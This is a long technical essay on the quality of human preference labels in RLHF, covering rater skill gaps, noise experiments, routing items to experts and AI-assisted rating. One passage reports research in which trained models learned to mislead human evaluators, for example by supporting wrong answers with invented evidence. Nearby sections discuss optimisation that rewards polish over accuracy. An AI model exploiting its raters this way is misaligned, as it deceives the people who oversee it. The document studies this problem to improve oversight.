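Developers usually collect labels in rounds, and in each round raters compare answers from the latest model. As the model improves, obviously bad answers become rarer and the two answers in a pair are more often similar in quality. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's account of how it trained a chatbot, reports that the share of pairs that raters called nearly equal rose sharply over successive batches. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta also made the prompts more complex as Llama 3 improved.

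Reward models are also less accurate on these later pairs. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's final reward model predicted the raters' choices 74% of the time for answers from early models. Its accuracy fell to 70% for answers that an earlier reward model had picked as the best of several, and to 67% for answers from models trained with human feedback. Llama 2's helpfulness reward model was right on 80.7% of pairs that raters called significantly different and 54.7% of those they called nearly equal.

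These figures measure agreement with the raters, so they combine the reward model's mistakes with the raters' own. If labels on nearly equal pairs are right only 60% of the time, even a perfect reward model will match only 60% of them. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons after three days. They preferred the same answer again in 73.9% of cases where they had first called it much better and 58.6% of cases where they had called it slightly better. With only 75 comparisons in total, that difference could be due to chance, but it is in the expected direction.

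Mistakes on truly close pairs do little harm, and Meta's researchers say accuracy on clearly different answers matters most for the chatbot. But raters' judgements can't show which pairs are truly close. A rater who misses a false claim in an otherwise excellent answer may call the pair nearly equal, even though one answer is much better. If visible faults disappear first as models improve, more of the pairs that seem close will actually differ a lot in quality.

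Labels on harder pairs can still be more useful than labels on easier ones. Anthropic trained two models on about 44,000 comparisons each. One dataset contained only answers from early models, and the other was an even mix of the three kinds of answers. Crowd workers clearly preferred the model trained on the mix, probably because its reward model had seen answers more like the ones it would have to score. But crowd workers were also the judges, so the experiment can't show whether the model had fewer of the faults they overlook.

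Developers could widen the margins by asking raters to compare answers to different questions. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that this increases the average margin if the quality of answers to each question follows a bell curve or a similar shape. The proof assumes that raters judge these pairs as well as they judge pairs of answers to the same question, which may not hold if they are comparing a good recipe with a mediocre mathematical proof.

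### Optimising for what raters can see

Training or selecting for high scores can turn a small weakness in the labels into a large one in the answers. Suppose answers vary in polish, which anyone can see, and in accuracy, which takes skill to check. The two are independent and follow bell curves. Two answers that differ by one standard deviation in polish make an easy pair, and two that differ by one standard deviation in accuracy make a hard pair. The reward model adds up the leads from the table above, so with unskilled labels it gives an answer 3.48 points for each standard deviation of polish and 0.41 for each standard deviation of accuracy.

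If the developer generates 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, its accuracy will be 0.85 standard deviations above average with skilled labels but only 0.29 with unskilled ones, because unskilled labels lead to selection almost entirely for polish. If unskilled raters pick the more accurate of two equally polished answers only 45% of the time, the accuracy of the chosen answer falls to 0.14 standard deviations below average.

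Accuracy can fall even without misleading pairs if polish and accuracy are negatively correlated. Hosking and colleagues, for example, found that assertive answers contained more errors than cautious ones. With skilled labels, a correlation below −0.36 would make the chosen answer less accurate than average, while with unskilled labels, a correlation below −0.12 would be enough.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in human judgements. They trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then asked people to decide within a few minutes whether the outputs were correct. People approved more of the models' outputs after the training than before it, although hardly any more were correct. The evaluators' error rate rose by 7 to 16 percentage points across three experiments. The trained models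 had learned, for instance, to support wrong answers with invented evidence.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that this was ordinary training. They found that the reward models in the question-answering experiments were never given the passage, so they could not check an answer against it. The language model was given so little of the passage that about 87% of the questions were unanswerable. When they supplied the full passage in one of the experiments, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, but they also switched to a newer language model and changed the prompts. They did not repeat the human evaluation.

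Wen and colleagues replied that withholding the passage simulates the situation of people who don't have time to check a long text. If so, the experiment represents an extreme skill gap, in which the reward contains almost no information about accuracy. It is reasonable evidence that models can learn to exploit such a gap, but weak evidence of how much they exploit the smaller gaps in ordinary preference data.

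New labels can correct some of these problems by penalising tricks that the model learned in the previous round. In simulations, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that optimising too hard did less harm with each round, though the improvement levelled off after about three rounds. But the simulations used a fixed reward model in place of human raters, and its scores defined what counted as good, so no fault could go undetected. Human raters who can't see a fault in the first round will probably miss it again in the second.

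### Experiments that add errors to preference labels

Researchers often corrupt labels on purpose to test how much noise preference training can tolerate, and many spread the errors evenly. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) flipped labels for reward models, and *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) did the same for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that skips the reward model. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced labels with random ones.

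| Study | Errors added | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* | Random flips | Little loss of accuracy until 30–40% of labels were flipped |
| *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* | 40% of labels flipped | Accuracy fell from 63.6% to 55.2% |
| *Beyond Binary Preferences* | 25%, 50% and 100% of labels random | Benchmark scores of 0.804, 0.757 and 0.532 |

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, the reward models' predicted probabilities moved towards 50% while their rankings held up, as the calculation for random flips suggests. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, scores fell most on difficult chat and reasoning questions. A smaller gap between two responses' scores makes it easier for the reward model's other mistakes to reverse their order, so label errors may do the most harm on hard pairs even when they are spread evenly.

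These experiments imitate the careless raters of the coin-toss formula better than they imitate unskilled ones. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, compared even and uneven errors directly. They treated a large reward model's choices as the correct labels, corrupted those labels, and trained a smaller language model on them with DPO. They produced errors in three ways: flipping labels at random, applying the temperature formula, and adding random noise to each answer's score before comparing the answers. Errors of the last two kinds fall mainly on pairs with small margins.

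At the same overall error rate, the three kinds of errors did similar harm. Below an error rate of 30%, ten more points of error lowered the trained model's win rate against its starting version by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered the win rate by 20 to 30 points. The trained model still won more than half of its comparisons when 45% of the labels were wrong.

The experiment can't rule out that it matters where the errors fall, because it leaves out the most worrying part of a skill gap. Errors that follow the temperature formula divide every lead by the same number, so they don't change the relative weight of different qualities. The unskilled raters in the running example, however, shrink the lead on a hard pair much more than on an easy one. The experiment also contained no misleading items, since no kind of error made the worse answer the more likely choice on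 any pair.

In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) trained simulated robots on comparisons of movements, with 10–40% of the labels wrong. They tied the errors to particular features of the movements. In some tests, for example, errors were more likely when two movements were similar. A leading method for finding wrong labels often lost its advantage with such errors, and methods that did not try to find wrong labels did better in most settings. In a walking task, however, the leading method did better with errors linked to how hard the robot pushed its joints than with evenly spread errors.

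Li and colleagues also describe errors that depend on the margin, but their version reverses every label among the closest pairs. That is harsher than a skill gap, because even people who can't judge close pairs will get about half of them right.

*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) imitates a shared shortcut by flipping labels to favour shorter answers. Its training method, which gives less weight to pairs that look fragile, was more accurate than its competitors with both this kind of error and random flips. Like the methods that judge raters by their agreement, it might still fail if most raters use the same shortcut.

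### Whether hard pairs are harmful in themselves

Other experiments vary the difficulty of the pairs without changing the labels. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025, *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*) trained reference models on half of a dataset and classed pairs in the other half as difficult if those models predicted their labels badly. Including the difficult pairs in DPO training lowered the win rate by 9.4%.

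Gao, Li and colleagues tested whether wrong labels were to blame by flipping the labels on the most difficult 40% of pairs. This didn't prevent the loss, and they concluded that label errors weren't the main cause. But flipping can help only if most of the labels are wrong. If 60% of the labels on hard pairs are right, flipping them all leaves 40% right. The test therefore rules out mostly wrong labels as the cause, but not the noisy labels that unskilled raters would produce.

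*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reported the opposite result for a narrower group of pairs. The 20% of pairs with the lowest estimated preference strength harmed the reward model, and flipping their labels improved it. Most of those labels were probably wrong, or at least inconsistent with the rest of the data.

Difficulty also depends on the model that learns from the labels. Gao, Li and colleagues found that a model with 3 billion parameters did best when trained on the easiest 64% of pairs, while one with 14 billion could use 81%. The largest current models can probably learn from more of the hard pairs, if the labels are right.

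In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) show that part of the harm comes from the training method. They divided a dataset by how far apart the two answers' ratings were, and DPO worked worst on the pairs with the closest ratings. When two answers are nearly identical, DPO can make both less likely, even if the label is correct. Training the model only to imitate the preferred answer in these pairs improved the results. A wrong label also does less harm with imitation, since the model isn't pushed away from the other answer and either answer may be a good example.

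Both studies relied heavily on UltraFeedback, a dataset rated by AI models. They show that hard pairs can damage training, but not how much of that damage a more skilled human rater would prevent.

### When errors on hard items spoil predictions on easy ones

A reward model uses the same parameters to score every answer, so errors on hard pairs can affect its predictions on easy ones. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman described this problem in *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models* (2009), well before RLHF became common. They assume that raters agree on easy items and label hard ones at random. Learning methods can usually tolerate errors scattered across all items, but hard items tend to share features, so errors on them can form a cluster that a model learns as a pattern. They call the resulting mistakes on easy items *hard case bias*.

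How serious this is depends on the learning method. For a method that minimises the number of mistakes on its training data, the worst possible bias shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training items, so a hundred times as much data makes it ten times smaller. With the voted perceptron, the bias can stay the same however much data there is. Reward models minimise a different penalty, so neither result applies to them directly.

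Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2014), in *Difficult Cases*, then found the bias in real labels. Twenty students marked whether each word in a text was related in meaning to an earlier word. The researchers called a word easy if at least 17 students marked it as related or at least 18 marked it as unrelated. They trained a simple classifier on different groups of words, using two measures of how closely words are related, one based on newspaper text and one on a dictionary.

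| Training words | Accuracy on easy words | Accuracy on hard words |
|---|---|---|
| Easy only | 78.1% | 64.3% |
| Easy and hard | 76.4% | 65.4% |
| Hard only | 62.0% | 62.6% |

Adding hard words lowered accuracy on easy ones by 1.7 points, a small but statistically significant loss over 25 random divisions of the data. About two-thirds of the students agreed on the label for a typical hard word, so these labels weren't purely random. Adding the words on which the students split almost evenly made little further difference.

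The cause was a conflict between the hard and easy words. The dictionary measure linked "deck" to "buy", for example, because "deck" can mean a packet of illegal drugs and "buy" can mean bribe. Most students rightly saw no connection in the text. From such cases, the classifier learned to give the dictionary measure less weight, and then missed easy connections such as the one between "stall" and "market". The share of easy related words it found fell from 53.3% when it was trained on easy words alone to 42.2% after the hard ones were added.

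So unreliable labels cause this bias only when the hard items differ systematically from easy items with the same label and the model is too limited to treat them separately. A large reward model can represent far more than two features, which should reduce the conflict. But if raters judge by smoothness whenever they can't check the facts, the reward model may learn to reward smoothness everywhere. It could then score a smooth answer too highly despite an error that any rater would have noticed.

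### What limits the harm

The most hopeful argument is that errors average out, as they do in a majority vote when raters make mistakes independently. A reward model doesn't need many labels on each pair, because it can combine evidence from many similar pairs. This fits Stiennon and colleagues' finding that even low-confidence labels were worth including.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, make the argument precise. They treat the quality of possible answers as a bell curve with standard deviation σ and prove a limit on how much M comparisons can improve the average answer:

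improvement ≤ σ × sqrt(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2qM)))

Here q is the share of answers that suit a prompt, and K limits how far the trained model can move from its original behaviour. The same limit applies whether labels are perfect or contain Bradley-Terry errors. Even with these errors, a developer can get close to the best answer by comparing each answer with many others and choosing the one that wins most often.

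In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, Aouad and colleagues found the same pattern when about a third of the labels were wrong, mostly on close pairs, but they needed more comparisons for the same improvement. If every comparison is relevant (q = 1), going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit on improvement by only about 40%. The argument assumes that the better answer is always the more likely choice, so it doesn't cover misleading pairs.

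*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes a system for making chatbot characters more engaging, found that labels on which raters disagreed could still train useful reward models, but it warns that factual tasks may need stricter agreement.

Easy pairs can also teach a model something about hard ones. In the 2014 experiment, the classifier trained only on easy words did slightly better on hard words than the one trained on hard words, which had learned to call almost every word unrelated. Easy pairs can help a reward model in the same way if the same qualities decide both easy and hard pairs. A model that has learned from obvious factual errors might also penalise subtle ones if it can detect them. Otherwise it has to rely on signs that accompany obvious errors, and a polished answer may lack those signs.

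Developers can also change the training penalty. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Preference Re-ranking* (2025) gives the formula for label smoothing, which assumes that each label has a chance ε of being wrong:

penalty = (1 − ε) × penalty for the recorded choice + ε × penalty for the opposite choice

Smoothing prevents extreme confidence, but on average it has the same effect as flipping a further share ε of the labels. With ε at 10%, the lead that unskilled labels give on a hard pair would shrink from 0.41 to 0.32, when it should grow to 1.66. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, smoothing made almost no difference to accuracy, which was 55.3% with 40% of labels flipped. The paper's own method reached 58.8%, but it also beat ordinary DPO by 2.6 points without added errors, so much of its advantage may not come from tolerating noise.

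Other methods try to undo random flips by solving the earlier formula for p. If a share p′ of the recorded labels choose A, the corrected share is (p′ − e) / (1 − 2e). This works if every label has the same chance e of flipping. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) tests several noise-tolerant methods under this condition, with 20% and 40% of labels flipped.

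The correction fails badly when the errors come from a skill gap. If a developer assumed that the unskilled raters' extra errors were spread evenly, with e at 15.7%, the correction would raise their 60% on hard pairs to only 65%, still far from 84%. It would raise their 97% on easy pairs to an impossible 118%, and training would keep pushing the scores within those pairs further apart.

Correcting for a skill gap requires knowing who gave each label and how reliable that person is on that kind of item. Pooling the labels loses this information. *PEBS* (2026) similarly argues that when raters use a 0–100 scale differently, a reward model trained on their pooled scores fits an average rater who may not exist.

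Giving each rater a single temperature is better but still too simple. For the unskilled raters in the running example, any single value would give their labels too much weight on hard pairs or too little on easy ones.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) lets a rater's reliability vary with the context. Its algorithm alternates between improving the reward model and the estimates of reliability, much as expectation-maximisation does for labels. It also estimates how uncertain each score is, so a developer can choose the answer with the highest lower bound on its score. This guards against choosing an answer that scores well only because the labels provide little information about it. The method helps less when raters make the same mistakes, because the reward model's scores can then be wrong even when their estimated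 uncertainty is low.

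## Dividing the work between experts, crowds and AI assistance

A skill gap is hard to correct for after the labels are collected, so it may be better to change how people produce them. A developer can send hard items to experts, collect more labels for each item, train only on easy items, or give unskilled raters AI assistance.

### When an expert is cheaper than a crowd

Routing means sending easy items to a crowd and hard ones to experts. On a hard item in the running example, the majority of 25 unskilled raters is about as accurate as one skilled rater, so sending it to an expert saves money if an expert label costs less than 25 unskilled ones. The developer can lower that threshold to about 21 labels on average by collecting the crowd's labels one at a time and stopping once an answer has 13 votes, since the remaining labels can't change the result.

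On an easy item, an expert is rarely worth the money. Two unskilled raters, with a third to break ties, are right 99.7% of the time, compared with 99% for the expert, and use only 2.06 labels on average.

Suppose an expert label costs ten times as much as an unskilled one, and a developer has 1,000 items to label, half of them easy and half hard. The table gives costs as multiples of the price of one unskilled label.

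| Plan | Cost | Labels right |
|---|---|---|
| One unskilled rater for every item | 1,000 | 78.5% |
| An expert for a random half, one unskilled rater for the rest | 5,500 | 85.0% |
| An expert for hard items, one unskilled rater for easy ones | 5,500 | 90.5% |
| An expert for hard items, three unskilled raters for easy ones | 6,500 | 91.9% |
| One expert for every item | 10,000 | 91.5% |
| 25 unskilled raters for hard items, three for easy ones | 14,000 | 92.2% |

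Routing with three raters on easy items is slightly more accurate than using experts for everything and costs about a third less. Routing and the random half both use 500 expert labels, so comparing them shows how much of the benefit comes from choosing the right items.

These figures make the crowd look more accurate than it is, because they treat raters' mistakes as independent. If raters tend to make the same mistakes, even an unlimited crowd may be less accurate than one expert on hard items.

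### What experts and general raters earn

Advertised pay suggests that many experts cost less than 25 times as much as a general rater. Bloomberg reported in October 2026 that recruiters were offering up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for condensed matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Lu's *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (2025) gives $15 an hour for entry-level annotators, but this is only a rough guide because it comes from a recruitment company's blog.

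At these rates, an attorney costs about 27 times as much per hour as a general rater, a physicist 11 times and an engineer 8 times. But developers care about the cost per label, and experts may take longer on each one. A physicist who spent twice as long as a general rater on a hard item would cost 23 times as much per label, which is close to the break-even point.

Pay is also a poor guide to skill. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares the rates advertised by companies that recruit raters. On 4 December 2026, the rates offered to US residents for work in law, medicine and finance ranged from $24 an hour at the lowest-paying company to $300 at the highest-paying one. For a typical kind of work, the highest rate was 4.35 times the lowest. Some of these differences probably reflect seniority or harder tasks, but a developer who pays more without testing raters on hard gold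 items can't know whether the extra money buys accuracy.

Expert labels can be cheap when the task is short. In *Predicting Annotation Difficulty to Improve Task Routing and Model Performance*, people with advanced medical training marked the treatments in 2,000 abstracts for $3,000, or $1.50 per abstract.

### Predicting which items are hard

A developer has to estimate an item's difficulty before deciding who should label it. Suppose a program sorts only 80% of items correctly by difficulty, and the developer still sends half of all items to experts. In the example above, accuracy falls from 90.5% with perfect sorting to 88.3%, so the program keeps 60% of the advantage over choosing items at random.

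The simplest signal that an item needs an expert is disagreement among unskilled raters. The developer collects three unskilled labels for every item and calls in an expert if they differ. In the running example, this would send 9% of easy items and 72% of hard ones to the expert. Labeling 1,000 items would cost about as much as 7,000 unskilled labels, and 91% of the resulting labels would be right. This costs more than perfect routing because the developer has to buy three unskilled labels before learning anything about the item.

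Sending an expert only the items on which three unskilled raters disagree works badly for misleading items. If nine in ten unskilled raters would choose the same wrong answer, all three will choose it 73% of the time, and the expert won't see the item. A developer can catch some of these mistakes by also sending the expert a random sample of the unanimous items.

Another approach is to predict difficulty from the item itself. *Predicting Annotation Difficulty* describes a program trained to estimate how badly crowd workers would do on a sentence from its text alone. Its predictions correlated at 0.55 to 0.62 with the paper's difficulty scores. Those scores came from comparing the crowd's labels with another model's, so they could flag sentences in which every crowd worker had missed the same phrase. A score based on disagreement among workers would have marked these sentences as easy. Some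 were flagged because the labeling model was wrong, but others were truly difficult.

They then tested routing directly by having experts relabel 1,000 abstracts chosen for their difficult sentences and another 1,000 chosen at random. They trained a system on different mixtures of labels to find treatments in abstracts, and tested it on abstracts that medical experts had labelled. The table gives its F1 score, which combines the share of the words it marked that were correct with the share of the correct words that it found.

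| Training labels | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Crowd only | 65.3 |
| Experts on 1,000 random abstracts, crowd on the rest | 68.3 |
| Crowd only, with less weight on difficult sentences | 68.8 |
| Experts on the 1,000 most difficult abstracts, crowd on the rest | 70.3 |
| Experts on both sets, crowd on the rest | 70.6 |

Expert labels helped more on difficult abstracts than on random ones. Having experts relabel the 600 most difficult abstracts gave a score of 68.1, nearly as good as having them relabel 1,000 chosen at random. Giving difficult sentences less weight achieved about two-thirds of the gain from routing difficult abstracts to experts, and it needed no experts, so a developer should probably try it first. Experts helped mainly by labelling treatments that the crowd had missed, so the result may not apply to tasks in which raters choose between two answers.

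### Confidence as a signal of difficulty

Raters can also report how sure they are, which would be an easy way to find items for review if unsure raters were wrong more often. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), two of the researchers watched 257 clips of simulated robots, scored how well each robot had completed its task, and rated their own confidence as high, medium or low. Their scores differed from the automatic benchmark by an average of 0.19 (on a scale from 0 to 1) when confidence was high, 0.32 when it was medium and 0.27 when it was low.

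Reviewing only the low-confidence ratings would therefore have missed the least accurate group. The researchers suggest reviewing every rating that isn't high-confidence, but call the evidence tentative because the margins of error overlap. The benchmark also gave high scores to some humanoid robots that moved in bizarre ways, so a confident rater who marked them down would count as inaccurate.

Other evidence also suggests that raters' confidence is a limited guide to label quality. The people who could barely recognise AI-written articles were nearly as confident as those who almost always could. In OpenAI's summarisation project, low-confidence labels were still worth including in the training data. Confidence may therefore help in deciding what to check, but low confidence is a weak reason to discard a label, and confidence won't reveal items that mislead raters who feel sure.

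### Letting an AI rater handle the items it is sure about

AI systems can label items too, and researchers can use the systems' uncertainty to choose which items to send to people. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tried this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences from chatbot answers, each either accurate or inaccurate. Their AI rater searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its verdict was the most common judgement, and its confidence was the share of valid judgements that matched that verdict.

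The AI rater was right on 87.7% of sentences. Individual human raters averaged 75.1%, and their majority vote was right on 80.6%. The researchers had screened these raters for general competence but not for fact-checking. They then gave people the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower.

| Sentences | AI rater | Human majority |
|---|---|---|
| 280 with low AI confidence | 60.5% | 71.3% |
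| The other 1,638 | 92% | 82% |

The second row follows from the published totals. The AI's accuracy fell by about 32 points on the sentences it was unsure about, while the human majority's fell by 11. Using the human votes on those sentences and the AI's verdicts on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. That figure may be slightly optimistic, because the researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy.

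The AI was also wrong on about 236 sentences, and it was confident on about 125 of them, so no person checked those. These are misleading items for the AI itself. As AI raters improve, ordinary raters will do better than the AI on fewer items, and a developer may need experts even for those few.

### Choosing the rater as well as the item

Active learning is a method in which a program repeatedly chooses which label to request next. Zhao, Zhang and Sukthankar (2018), in *An Active Learning Approach for Jointly Estimating Worker Performance and Annotation Reliability*, built a version on GLAD, the model that estimates raters' expertise and items' easiness together. Their program starts with two labels per item from randomly chosen workers. It then repeats the following steps until the budget runs out:

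1. It estimates every worker's expertise, every item's easiness and how probable each answer is.
2. It picks the item whose answer is most uncertain.
3. It sends that item to the worker with the highest estimated expertise who hasn't yet labelled it.

Zhao and colleagues simulated 8 good and 16 bad workers on 500 easy and 250 hard items, with the same accuracies as in the original GLAD simulation. Their program reached almost 100% accuracy with about 3,300 labels, while choosing workers and items at random reached 94% with 5,500 labels.

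Nearly half of those 3,300 labels came from the random start, before the program had any estimate of which workers were good. A developer who already knew this could have given each item to one good worker and had 98% of the items labeled correctly with 750 labels. Gold items might identify the good workers with fewer labels, especially if the gold items are hard.

The simulation also understates the method's cost, because it assumes every worker's label costs the same, while the program sends most of the work to the best workers, who may charge more and have limited time. If a bad worker looks best early on, the program may keep choosing that person, so Zhao and colleagues also tested versions that sometimes pick someone else. Shared mistakes remain a problem, because the program may treat an answer as settled when the first two workers make the same mistake.

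### More labels for each item, or more items

A developer with only one kind of rater still has to decide how many times to label each item. A budget of 3,000 labels, for example, could cover 3,000 items once or 1,000 items three times. Lin, Mausam and Weld (2014) studied this choice in *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)* by training classifiers on simulated workers' labels. They found that the better option depends on the model, the workers' accuracy and the budget.

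Repeated labelling helps to stop a flexible model from memorising wrong labels. This matters less for a simple model, which can't fit every wrong label, so the errors tend to cancel out. With workers who were right 55% of the time, repeated labelling gave better results than single labelling on 5 of 12 real data sets. Those were the five with at least 100 features, which gave the classifier more freedom to fit errors.

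Repeated labelling helps most when workers are moderately accurate. A majority vote of three raises accuracy to 84% when each worker is right 75% of the time, but only to 57% when each is right 55% of the time. Workers who are nearly always right don't need checking.

Labelling each item several times did better than labelling more items once each when the budget was small, but the result reversed when the budget was large. In one simulation, single labels overtook repeated ones at about 60,000 labels when workers were 75% accurate, and at about 4,000 when they were 55% accurate.

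The amount of data a model needs to cope with noise helps explain the effect of the budget. In the error bound that Lin and colleagues use, the number of items needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/(2p − 1)², where p is the accuracy of the labels. Three unskilled raters can each label a different hard item at 60% accuracy, or combine their labels on one item at 65%. By this measure, the three separate labels are worth about 1.4 times as much as the combined one on hard items, and about 2.7 times as much on easy items. Combining labels discards information that a model could use if it had enough data to average out the errors itself.

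It isn't obvious whether a reward model gains more from repeated labels or from single labels on more items. It is extremely flexible, which favours repeated labels, but developers may train it on hundreds of thousands of comparisons, which favours single ones. Lin and colleagues also assumed that every worker is equally accurate on every item. They note that repeated labels should be more valuable when skill varies, because overlapping work shows which raters to trust. Neither choice helps with misleading items, because more labels strengthen the wrong answer and more items of the same kind repeat it.

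The best choice is different for tests of finished models. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) describes simulations at Google based on ratings of toxicity, chatbot safety and other partly subjective qualities. The simulations varied the number of items from 100 to 50,000 and the number of raters per item from 1 to 500 to check how reliably each design could detect a real difference between two models.

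Adding items helps more than adding raters when a test measures how often a model matches the majority's answer. A test meant to capture the range of opinion often needs more than ten raters per item, well above the usual one to five. With the right balance of items and raters, about 1,000 ratings in total could be enough.

These results don't say how many labels a training set needs, and they concern differences of opinion more than differences in skill.

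### Training only on easy items

If unskilled raters label hard items badly enough to harm a model, a developer could train the model only on easy items and hope that what it learns also applies to hard ones. Researchers call this transfer easy-to-hard generalisation.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, measured it with this formula:

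share of gap recovered = (easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained)

All three terms are accuracies on hard questions. "Easy" is for a model trained on easy questions, "hard" is for one trained on hard questions, and "untrained" is for one given no examples. If "easy" were 58%, "hard" 60% and "untrained" 50%, training on easy questions would have recovered 80% of the gap between "untrained" and "hard".

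In their experiments on science, mathematics and general knowledge, easy training usually recovered 70–100%. They suggest that a few examples are enough to draw out knowledge the model already has. The effect weakened as the difference in difficulty between training and test questions grew. On college science questions, training on eighth-grade questions recovered 74%, compared with 57% for third-grade questions.

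Hase and colleagues also tested training labels with twice the error rate on hard questions as on easy ones. On a set of science questions, training on easy data produced better results on hard questions than training on hard data once the error rates reached about 10% for easy questions and 20% for hard ones. The unskilled rater in the running example has error rates of 3% on easy items and 40% on hard ones, a much larger ratio, which should favour easy items more strongly.

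A reward model might generalise better than the model it trains, because judging an answer can be easier than producing one. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on competition mathematics problems from the three easiest of five levels, then used them to score answers to harder problems. Using these scores to choose among a model's answers worked better than taking its most common answer, including on the hard problems. In some tests, reinforcement learning with the easy-trained reward model also beat ordinary training that used problems from every level.

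Later work is less encouraging. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, used answers from thousands of language models and the Rasch model to sort questions from six data sets into ten levels of difficulty. They then trained models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped most on neighbouring levels and less on more distant ones, and sometimes the trained model did worse than before training.

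This doesn't directly contradict the 2024 results, because the two teams mean different things by "hard". Kordi and colleagues found that difficulty for language models had little relation to most measures of difficulty for people. Questions that people find easy may therefore include many that models find hard, which could be why Hase and colleagues' easy data worked so well. Human difficulty is the relevant kind for deciding which labels to trust, so leaving out items people find hard may be safer than Kordi and colleagues' results suggest.

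The training method may also matter. Kordi and colleagues trained their models to imitate correct answers. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained models on easier planning problems and found that every method except this kind of plain imitation improved results on harder ones. A form of reinforcement learning worked best. But the harder problems mainly needed more steps of the same kind, which is a favourable case for generalising from easy problems to hard ones.

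Preference data often lacks that advantage, because a model can learn the wrong lesson from easy items. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether misleading cues would impair methods that use labels for easy items or no labels. For example, they had a character in a mathematics question agree with one of two solutions, chosen at random. They also tested data sets in which nearly every example was correct, and questions with no definite answer. No method performed reliably on any of these problems, and combining the two approaches helped only partly.

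Their easy data consisted only of statements about which of two numbers was larger, so broader data might have done better. But the problem resembles the one in the sisters' loan example. If the accurate summary is also the smoother one in nearly every easy comparison, a reward model can't learn which quality earned the label. It needs some comparisons in which the smoother summary is wrong. Unskilled raters tend to mislabel those, but leaving out every hard item would remove them.

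A developer could instead remove only the hardest items. In *Predicting Annotation Difficulty*, discarding the 4–6% of sentences with the highest predicted difficulty slightly improved the trained system, and discarding up to about 10% did not make it worse. Or the developer could keep a small number of hard items and pay experts to label them.

### Giving raters help from an AI

An AI assistant might let an unskilled rater judge items that would otherwise need an expert. Researchers can test this with *sandwiching*, in which non-experts do a task with an AI's help and experts then evaluate the results, as Sun and colleagues describe. The name refers to the AI's ability, which lies between the non-experts' and the experts'. If the AI's help raised an unskilled rater's accuracy on hard items from 60% to 72%, it would close half the gap with the skilled rater's 84%.

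Sandwiching needs experts who can check the answers, so it can't directly test whether assistance helps on items that nobody can judge. Researchers hope that methods that work for non-experts today will later work for experts on tasks beyond their own ability.

Jain and colleagues ran a similar test. They gave their human raters help from the AI fact-checker and compared the results with labels from more careful human raters. They tried ten kinds of help. Some showed only search results and selected quotations, while others added the AI's reasoning, its verdict or its confidence.

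Showing raters only the evidence worked best on the sentences that the AI was unsure about. With this help, the combined system's accuracy rose from 89.3% to 91.3%. If accuracy didn't change on the sentences that the AI labelled alone, the raters' accuracy on the rest must have risen from 71% to about 85%. Some of that rise could be due to practice, because the later experiments drew on the same pool of raters.

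Showing raters the AI's verdict and confidence made them rely on it too much. The AI was right on only 60.5% of these sentences, so a rater who copied it would have done worse than the average majority vote of unassisted raters. Showing evidence was safer because raters could use a relevant quotation without accepting the AI's conclusion. The evidence helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong.

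As the raters improved with practice, the evidence stopped helping, and the kinds of help that pushed them most strongly towards the AI's answer became harmful. This suggests that help benefits unskilled raters more than skilled ones. It is the study's closest test of that question, but the raters differed in practice, not in professional expertise. A better test would give the same help to experts and non-experts on both easy and hard items.

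AI assistance can help unskilled raters while making skilled ones less accurate. Suppose an assistant is right on 75% of hard items and both raters in the running example copy it. The skill gap disappears because the unskilled rater's accuracy rises from 60% to 75% and the skilled rater's falls from 84% to 75%.

Copying also removes the independence that makes a crowd useful. When 25 unskilled raters work alone, their majority is right on 85% of hard items. If all 25 copy the assistant, their majority is right on only 75%, even though each rater has become more accurate. The raters would also agree perfectly, so a developer who judged quality by agreement would think the labels had improved.

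Jain and colleagues review earlier studies that found the same difficulty in other tasks. People working with an AI often do worse than the better of the two would alone. OpenAI's CriticGPT, a model that criticises other models' answers, outperformed individual people, but people who used it did no better than the model alone. In research on disinformation, written explanations made non-experts more accurate overall but led them to trust the AI blindly when it was wrong.

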